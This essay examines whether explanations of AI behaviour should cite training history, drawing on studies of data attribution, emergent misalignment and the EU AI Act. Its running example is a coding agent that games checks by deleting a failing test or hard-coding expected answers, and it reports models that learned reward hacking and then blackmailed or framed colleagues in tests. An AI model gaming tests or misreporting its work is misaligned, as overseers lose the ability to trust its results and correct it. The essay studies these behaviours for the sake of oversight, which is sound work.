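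The agent repairs the program. For an overseer who started at 50%, the probability that the agent's goal is to do the task is now (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 82%. A second overseer starts at 20% because they know that training rewarded passing the check without doing the task. After the same result, the second overseer's probability is (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 53%.

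A third overseer also knows that the agent practised on tests very like this one. *From personas to intentions* points out that training might improve a model's results on alignment tests without changing its underlying motives. If so, an agent that only wants to pass the check might repair the program 80% of the time in such a test, and a good result would mean very little:

| What the overseer knows | "Do the task" before the test | After a good result | After a bad result |
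|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about training | 50% | 82% | 11% |
| Training rewarded passing the check without doing the task | 20% | 53% | 3% |
| The same, and the agent practised on similar tests | 20% | 22% | 11% |

If the second overseer ran another, independent test with the same chances and got another good result, the figure would rise to 84%. In this example, knowing about the rewards therefore counts for about as much as one test. Knowing about the practice matters more, because it reduces how much the overseer can learn from any similar test.

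The 20% is the least certain number here, because an overseer who knows that training rewarded a shortcut still doesn't know how often such training produces an agent whose goal is to pass the check. Ideally, researchers would train many agents in the same way and count how many have that goal. The agent could also have a goal that the overseer hasn't thought of, just as someone watching CoinRun might not have thought of "go right".

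### How researchers trace a behaviour to its training

The overseers in the example already knew what training had rewarded, but in practice somebody has to find out. In principle, researchers could measure the influence of one training example by retraining the model without it and seeing what changes. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that this is computationally infeasible for large language models, so researchers have to estimate influence instead. Estimating it is also difficult, because each example's effect is spread thinly over a huge number of parameters.

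*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) makes such estimates for OLMo 2, an open language model. The model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". In the last stage of training, its developers had used 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The answers came from 20 language models, and the developers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade them.

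For each pair of answers, Xiao and Aranguri subtracted the model's internal activity on one answer from its activity on the other, which gave the direction in which the pair would push the model. They then found the direction that separated harmful answers from harmless ones in 150 cases of the unwanted behaviour, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched it. The pairs near the top included harmful requests for which the grader had preferred an answer that complied over one that refused. The ranking took about 12 hours on a powerful graphics processor and cost about $30, compared with $320 for an older method. But it measures only how closely a pair resembles the behaviour, so a highly ranked pair may not have caused it.

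Retraining provides stronger evidence. When Xiao and Aranguri removed the top 30,000 pairs and repeated the last stage of training, the rate of harmful answers fell from 7.63% to 2.86%. Removing 30,000 random pairs reduced it only to 6.67%, so the choice of pairs mattered. Swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on the top 30,000 pairs reduced the rate further, to 1.66%, but swapping them on 30,000 random pairs also reduced it, to 4.96%, so some of that improvement probably had little to do with the particular pairs. When they removed only 3,000 pairs, their ranking did worse than the older method, with a harmful answer rate of 5.13% against 3.75%.

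Every change required another round of training, so they tested only one behaviour this way. Retraining also produces a different model. The result shows that the removed pairs contributed to the behaviour, but the 2.86% that remained must have come from other causes or from pairs lower in the ranking.

Comparing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training, can show when a behaviour appeared. Before the last stage of training, OLMo 2 almost never complied with the harmful requests, with or without the extra instruction. The cause was therefore probably in that stage, though the comparison alone couldn't identify which pairs were responsible.

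OpenAI made similar comparisons to narrow down why ChatGPT mentioned goblins so often. After GPT-5.1 was released, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The Nerdy personality later accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as in other responses. This led OpenAI to the reward for that personality, and it then tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. But OpenAI doesn't report training a model with only that reward changed, so the published evidence that the reward caused the habit is weaker than the evidence about OLMo 2.

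### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training history would be especially useful if overseers could use it to anticipate unwanted behaviour that hasn't appeared yet. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without mentioning that it was insecure. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers in unrelated conversations. An overseer who saw only those answers would have had little reason to suspect that training on code had caused them.

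Reward hacking can spread in the same way. Jose and Stastny trained a language model on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. The model could earn the reward by quitting before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its program. Models that learned to cheat also did worse on tests of other misconduct, including tests where they could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that went through the training without learning to cheat showed no such change.

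In some training runs, the researchers added a prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was acceptable. These models also learned to cheat, but their scores for other misconduct were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. An overseer who saw a model trained with this prompt and one trained without it both cheat on a programming problem might attribute the same goal to them and expect the same behaviour elsewhere. Knowing how each was prompted in training would give the overseer a reason to expect their behaviour to differ.

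This finding may not hold for other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, ran similar experiments at the UK AI Security Institute. Jose and Stastny report that these experiments showed no measurable benefit from such prompts.

Jose and Stastny also tried to change in advance what the model would learn from cheating. Before the programming problems, they trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. If the model had really absorbed the message, cheating should have had little effect on its other behaviour,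 so asking it what it thought of cheating would have misled an overseer.

Another set of about 19,000 documents, which described reward hackers as favouring consequentialist ethics (judging acts by their results), had a delayed effect. Neither training on the documents nor learning to cheat was enough by itself to make the model much more consequentialist, but the two together were. An overseer who tested the model's ethics between these two stages would have found little unusual, but would have known what to look for later if they had read the documents. These experiments used one model and one set of problems, so the results may not apply to training in general.

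### Reasons to study the present system instead

Few overseers can get the records they would need. Xiao and Aranguri say they used OLMo 2 because no other recent and competitive open models come with the necessary training data and checkpoints. Even developers with full access can be slow to find a cause. OpenAI first clearly noticed the goblins in November 2025, but it had already started training GPT-5.5 by the time it traced them to the reward.

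The same training can also produce different results. Some of Jose and Stastny's models never learned to cheat, although they had the same problems and rewards as those that did. The CoinRun agent and its critic learned different goals from the same levels. *Models don't get reward* suggests why people who think of training simply as selection may expect too much of a training history. Training adjusts a network step by step, so it reaches some well-performing networks more easily than others. In reinforcement learning, the agent's changing behaviour also alters the experience it learns from, so a small early difference could grow. Luck doesn't always matter, though, since Langosco and colleagues got consistent behaviour when they repeated their training from different random starting points.

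Experiments on the finished system may reveal things that its training records can't. The CoinRun levels had no permeable walls during training, so no record of rewards could have revealed that the agent would go through one. In an experiment on OLMo 2, Xiao and Aranguri added the direction they had found to the internal activity of the version from before the last stage of training. Its compliance with harmful requests that came with a harmless instruction rose from 0% to as much as 29%, while its response to harmful requests alone hardly changed. Someone who knew about this direction might be able to predict the behaviour without knowing which training pairs had caused it, although Xiao and Aranguri found the direction by comparing checkpoints.

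Butlin considers an extreme case in which developers record what a reinforcement-learning agent does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a copy that does the same. He says that the original is an agent and the copy isn't, because their histories differ. He rejects looking only at present causes, partly because that would make it hard to distinguish an image classifier from a game-playing program, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. But an overseer who only wants to predict behavior could ignore the difference in history, because two systems that do the same thing in every situation can be predicted in the same way.

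However, no overseer sees a system in every situation. A real copy would match the original only in situations its training had covered, and might behave differently in others. An overseer can use training records to find out which situations were left out. For example, if the coding agent's developers had kept the test files locked throughout training, its clean record there would be little evidence of what it does when it can delete them. An overseer who knew this would test the agent on unlocked copies of the files before giving it access to the real ones.

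## Should an explanation include causal history, and for whom?

An evaluator who has to correct a coding agent needs to know about its training. A passenger in a self-driving car that is slowing down usually doesn't need to know how the car was trained. An applicant refused a loan may need to know about the system's training, but only if the reason for the refusal looks strange. All three need an explanation accurate enough for their purpose, but philosophers and engineers disagree about how accurate that is.

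### When reasons are enough

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, considers people who want to judge whether a decision was justified. When a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to know what persuaded the majority, for example that the ban would protect local parks. They don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that a machine doing a human decision-maker's job should normally have to meet the same standard. He thinks an explanation is often good enough if it has the structure of reasons and lets people predict what the system will decide.

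One of Zerilli's examples is a neural network that uses 80 facts about an offender to predict whether that person will reoffend. He treats those facts, and any generalisations the network has learned, as its beliefs. Suppose it has learned that offenders over 21 are high risk if their offence scores above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness. Anyone who knows this rule can predict that the network will class an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 as low risk. If the network counted Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, that belief alone would be grounds for a legal challenge, and nobody would need to study the network's layers.

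Goals play little part in this account. Zerilli admits that the network's goal, to assign a risk score, is almost trivial. A parole officer might secretly want to help a friend, but Zerilli thinks it safe to assume that a machine learning system has no ulterior motives and simply acts on its beliefs. That assumption is reasonable for the systems he discusses, which learn from labelled examples, but it isn't safe for a coding agent, because rewards for passing tests could have taught it to pursue something other than a working program.

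Zerilli also accepts that an explanation without beliefs or desires would do just as well if it were equally short and predictive. His argument therefore supports brief explanations that people can check against a system's behaviour, whether or not they mention goals. But an applicant who sees only one refusal can't tell whether the bank's explanation would predict its other decisions, so someone with access to the system has to check for them.

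However, he says people need a deeper explanation when the simple one predicts badly, when the system has malfunctioned, or when developers want to control or improve it. They may also need one when the system relies on a pattern that makes no sense to them. For example, a system might find that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. If a hospital used the system to decide who could go home, it might send away the people who most needed treatment.

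The explanation "This patient has asthma, which lowers the risk" would accurately describe the system's reason and predict its other recommendations. A doctor might find it odd but not be sure it was wrong, since some medical facts are surprising. To see why nobody should act on it, the doctor has to know how the patients in the training data were treated, which is part of the system's training history.

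History is less important when a reason is obviously bad. Zerilli describes an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Anyone can reject "there is snow, so it is a wolf" without knowing where the pictures came from. But the developers need to know that the training pictures of wolves generally had snow, so they know which pictures to add.

### The flagpole and its shadow

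Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, set a stricter standard for robots that work among people. They argue that an explanation must represent the robot's actual operation and objectives, so it will often have to cover the action's cause, its purpose, and the social norms the robot took into account.

They use a well-known example from the philosophy of science to show why successful prediction isn't enough to explain something. Someone who knows the angle of the sun can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, a pattern in a robot's behaviour may allow good predictions without showing what produces the behaviour.

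Zerilli discusses a case in which a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in most datasets. An explanation cites race as the reason for a high score, although the model received no information about race. Zerilli says this explanation would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores, because it would have picked up a real connection. The explanation would be inaccurate, however, by the standard of Arnold and colleagues.

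Each side is right about a different use. A campaigner who wants to know whether the scores put one group at a disadvantage learns something important from the explanation. But anyone who will use an explanation to change something needs the actual cause. A developer who tries to fix the problem by deleting race from the inputs will find that race isn't one of them. Or suppose a bank's model counts a recent change of address against loan applicants, and the explanation cites a recent change of job because the two usually go together. The explanation may predict most refusals, but an applicant who stays in the same job for two years to improve their chances, and moves house in the meantime, will get another refusal.

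Accuracy of this kind doesn't require causal history. Arnold and colleagues show what they have in mind with a simulated robot that shops for its owner. The shop sells a watch and a pair of glasses, and the robot has enough money for only one of them. Its instructions are to leave the shop holding as many objects as possible, and not to shoplift. The second instruction, in the logical notation the researchers use, is:

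∀x. G ¬(holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore)

G means "now and at every later step", so the formula means that the robot must never leave the shop holding any object x that it hasn't bought. This rule takes priority over the instruction to collect objects, and one theft is worse than any number of failures to collect them. The robot therefore buys one item and leaves the other. It could accurately explain that it left the watch behind because it couldn't pay for it and its rule against shoplifting comes first. This explanation includes a cause, a purpose and a norm, but not who wrote the rules or why.

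A language model has no list of rules like this. Arnold and colleagues mention the view that people should not use opaque systems where a direct explanation is essential. A less drastic way to respect their standard is to report what the system did under several conditions and present any goal as an inference from those results. They are right that a made-up purpose can do harm. If a robot says it was "just trying to help" but nothing in its design corresponds to helping, it is being used to manipulate people.

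Even an accurate explanation may not be what somebody needs. Arnold and colleagues describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped on the sloping part of the kerb to wait for a crossing light, leaving a student in a wheelchair stuck in the road. "It is waiting for the light to change" would have been true, but the student needed the robot to move. The student did not need to know why the robot had chosen that spot, but the company's engineers did, so that they could make the change to the robot's map that the company had promised.

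### Reasons why and reasons for which

A reason can explain what a machine does without being a reason the machine acted on. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, the philosopher Sandis (2021) gives the example of someone who misses a lecture by oversleeping. Oversleeping explains why they missed it, but they didn't decide to stay away because of it. If they keep oversleeping and go to see a doctor about it, oversleeping is also the reason they act on.

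Sandis says there are certainly reasons why robots behave as they do. He calls their programming the structuring cause, and the environment in which they act supplies the triggering cause. Whether a robot can act in light of a consideration that it takes to favour the action is a separate question. He thinks this question matters because when machines make important decisions for people, those people will want the machines to decide for reasons.

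Training plays much the same role for a coding agent as programming does for one of Sandis's robots. The agent's training is therefore the structuring cause of the test's deletion, and the failure message is the triggering cause. An overseer can accept both claims without deciding whether the agent deleted the test for a reason. Causal history is therefore useful to people who disagree about whether AI systems have goals, because they can still agree on what the developers rewarded and what was in the agent's input.

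To help check whether the agent deleted the test because it believed the test was out of date, we can run the agent again with a note in the file saying that the test is still required. If it still deletes the test, that belief was probably not its reason. If it leaves the test alone, the belief explanation gains some support, although a sceptic could say that the note only triggered a different response.

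*How Are Robots' Reasons for Action Grounded?* is more sceptical, arguing that a chain of "why?" questions has to end in something that justifies itself to the reasoner, and that only conscious feeling can do this. A robot without consciousness would therefore have reasons only because of what its programmers or users feel.

That may be right about what ultimately makes an action worth doing, but it fits the deleted test badly. The programmer wanted a working program and the developers presumably wanted satisfied customers, so nobody wanted the test deleted. An explanation that covered only what people wanted would leave out how the agent's behaviour diverged from those wants, which is what the overseer most needs to know.

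The difference between the two kinds of reason also matters to a rejected loan applicant. A correlation with the applicant's postcode may be a reason why the model gave a low score. The applicant can fairly ask whether the bank would defend that postcode as a reason for refusing a loan. If nobody at the bank would, the explanation gives a cause but no justification.

### Does it help to know that the system is artificial?

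Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, a doctoral thesis, defends explanations that refer to intentions. People are used to explaining behaviour this way, and he thinks it is ethical to let them treat a machine as if it had intentions, provided that they know it is a machine. He also thinks that a system should help people choose between an intentional and a mechanical interpretation, which gives four cases:

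| | User thinks it was deliberate | User thinks it was not deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour served the system's objective | Confirm the purpose | Correct the user by giving the purpose |
| Behaviour did not serve the objective | Correct the user by giving the fault or accident | Confirm the fault or accident |

This advice is sensible for a robot whose objective everybody knows. If a robot arm drops a cup because its gripper failed, its owner shouldn't look for a motive. But the table is hard to apply to the deleted test. If the agent's objective was to make the suite pass, the deletion served it and belongs in the top row. If its objective was to repair the program, the deletion belongs in the bottom row. The designer has to know the agent's goal before choosing an explanation, but people disagree about what that goal was. Papagni acknowledges part of this difficulty, noting that systems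 may struggle to identify their own errors or to infer how a user has interpreted them.

Telling people that a system is artificial keeps them from mistaking it for a human, but it does little to prevent over-attribution. The programmer always knew that the coding agent was a program and could still have wrongly believed that it was trying to repair the code.

Papagni also draws on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who held that people making sense of events look for plausible stories rather than accurate ones. Papagni concludes that an explanation should give people the best understanding of the likely causes, even if a more accurate account exists. Simplifying is unavoidable, and he is right that an explanation nobody understands has failed. However, a plausible story can easily include the wrong goal, since people who don't know the history tend to accept a purpose that fits well.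 Leaving out some true causes does much less harm than adding a false one.

### What history does to the impression of an agent

Six studies supported Malle and colleagues' predictions that people choose differently between reasons and the causal history of reasons when explaining their own behaviour than when explaining someone else's. The studies also suggest that the choice depends on what the speaker knows and what impression they want to give. For example, someone who doesn't know what Kim was thinking on election day can still explain her behaviour by saying that her family is apolitical.

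Causal history can describe the agent's character or something outside the agent. Malle and colleagues list "He is driven to achieve" and "That's the cultural norm there" as explanations of why a man called Ian worked 14 hours a day. Both give the background to his reasons, but only the first describes his character. Developers have the same choice when they explain the deleted test. They can say that the agent tends to take shortcuts, or that they rewarded it whenever the tests passed. Both statements may be true, and a company that wants to protect its reputation has a motive to choose the first.

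These studies were about people, so we can only infer what they imply for AI systems. Including causal history might correct the over-attribution of goals, but that probably depends on the wording. "Its training made it want the suite to pass" gives a history but still ascribes a desire, so it may strengthen the belief that the agent has goals of its own. "Its training rewarded runs in which it had deleted a test" ascribes no desire, although listeners may infer one.

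Causal history might also lead people to excuse the system. Malle and colleagues give the example of a man who used heavy drugs at a party and had grown up in a drug-dealing home. Many people would judge him less harshly after hearing about his childhood, because it suggests that he had less control over what he did. An AI system's lack of control may likewise reduce blame, but it is also a reason to rely on the system less. An overseer who accepts that an agent couldn't help deleting tests has more reason to lock the test files.

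Finally, causal history could direct attention to the developer. But in the bank-hacking experiments, adding a negligent company to the scenario mainly reduced blame for the user. An explanation that cites training may therefore mainly reduce blame for the programmer who used the agent.

People who want to reduce blame tend to talk about what they believed. Korman, Cusimano and colleagues (2014), in *Not so bad after all?*, asked people to recount an offence they had committed, rate the blame for it, explain it, and rate the blame again. Their explanations cited beliefs far more often than desires, but even citing beliefs no longer reduced blame when the initial rating was high. An explanation such as "I thought the test was out of date" from a coding agent is the kind that human offenders favour. An overseer should check such a claim before accepting it, particularly if the agent learned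 to explain itself from human writing.

An overseer also cannot count on the agent to supply its own history. Knobe and Malle say that Jessie, the tyrannical mother who punished her son, was probably unaware of being a tyrant when she did it. If asked why she punished him, she would have mentioned only the broken window. A model may likewise have no access to the training that shaped it, so this part of an explanation has to come from the developers' records.

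### What EU law asks for

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act deal with explaining systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 13 is about the organisations that use a system, such as a bank that buys a credit-scoring model. The provider must make the system transparent enough for them to interpret its output, and must give them instructions that state the system's intended purpose, accuracy and known risks, with information about the training data where appropriate.

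Under Article 14, the people who oversee an AI system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 86 gives anyone whom a decision significantly harms the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision.

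None of these articles requires a goal-based explanation of a particular act. The "intended purpose" in Article 13 is the use for which the provider supplies the system, such as scoring loan applications, which may differ from any goal the system acquired in training. The articles also don't require an account of the internal mechanism, as long as people can interpret the output. The only causal history they cover is the information about training data, which goes to the bank and not to the applicant. Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the bank, which may know little about how the provider trained the model.

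The three articles were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is less clear whether applicants can rely on Article 86 before the new dates, because it is in a different chapter from the other two articles but applies only to high-risk systems.

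Loan applicants benefit most from these rules. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval regime. A coding agent is not high-risk just because it writes code, so its evaluator may have to get training records by contract or by working for the developer.

### A passenger, an applicant and an evaluator

The following explanations are invented. In each pair, the second version adds history to the first.

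A passenger in a self-driving car notices it slowing down on an empty road:

- Without history: "The car is slowing down because a building hides the crossing ahead, and someone may be about to step out."
- With history: "Its developers made it slow down at hidden crossings after test cars had braked too late at them."

The first version lets the passenger look at the building, see that the explanation makes sense, and leave the controls alone. The second may be reassuring, but it takes time to hear and doesn't change what the passenger should do. Arnold and colleagues emphasise that people near a robot can't wait for a full account of how it works. Causal history becomes useful if something goes wrong repeatedly. If the car brakes at the same junction every morning because its map still shows a crossing that the council has removed, its owner would like to know that, so that somebody can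 correct the map.

A bank refuses an application for a loan:

- Without history: "Our scoring system rated your application as high risk, mainly because you have been a customer for only four months. It would have approved the same application from a customer of two years."
- With history: "The system learned this from loans we made between 2016 and 2020, when we charged new customers our highest interest rate."

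The first version lets the applicant correct the date if it is wrong, wait and apply again, or try a bank with a different rule. If it had cited something unlawful, such as ethnic origin, the applicant could also have challenged the decision. Zerilli asks no more than this of an explanation in most cases, provided the bank has checked that the explanation predicts other decisions and names the cause rather than something correlated with it.

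An applicant who receives the second version can also argue that new customers may have missed more payments because their loans cost more. If so, a short time with the bank is weak evidence of whether this applicant would repay a cheaper loan, and relying on it would be the same kind of mistake as the one about asthma. Few applicants could make this argument alone or check the bank's account of its old loans, but a consumer organisation or a regulator could. The bank should therefore make the history available without putting it in every letter.

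An evaluator has to decide whether a company can safely use the coding agent:

- Without history: "The agent deleted the failing test, and the suite then passed. We locked the test files and ran it 50 more times. It repaired the program in 12 runs, and in 38 it wrote the expected answer into the program. Its goal was probably to make the suite pass."
- With history: "In training, it earned a reward whenever the suite passed, including when it had deleted a test. The developers' own safety checks all used locked test files."

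The first version describes behaviour and marks the goal as an inference. The evaluator can use it to stop the release and to see that locking the files won't be enough, because the agent has another way to make the suite pass. With the second version, the evaluator can ask the developers to change the reward and can see that the safety checks are no evidence about deletion. But the evaluator shouldn't accept the history in place of the experiment, because the same rewards can produce agents with different goals.

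The evaluator's version would be a poor explanation for the passenger and the applicant, because the passenger can't use a count of 50 runs and the applicant can't rerun the bank's model. A company could still write one record of what happened, give each person the part they can act on, and let them ask for the rest.

### Explanations that people open when they want them

Experiments can test whether people would ask for the rest and understand it. Papagni tested explanations that people could choose to open. Participants used a supposed learning assistant on seven working days to prepare for quizzes. It appeared to recommend short extracts from longer texts, but researchers were secretly doing the work. On the fourth day, some participants received a wrong recommendation. Some participants could open information about how the assistant worked, and those in this group who received the wrong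 recommendation were also offered an explanation of that recommendation. The analysis used 171 complete sets of responses.

Access to an explanation at the start didn't increase trust. Interviews suggested that participants already trusted the assistant because they trusted the researchers. After the mistake, trust fell, and it recovered significantly faster in the group that was offered an explanation. The effect was strongest among people who dislike taking risks.

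The study measured trust, not understanding, so it can't show whether the explanations helped anyone predict when the assistant would go wrong again. Faster recovery of trust is good only if the assistant deserved that trust. The explanations helped trust recover even though some participants never opened them. The interviews suggested that having explanations available made the assistant seem more transparent, so a company could regain some trust with an explanation that nobody reads.
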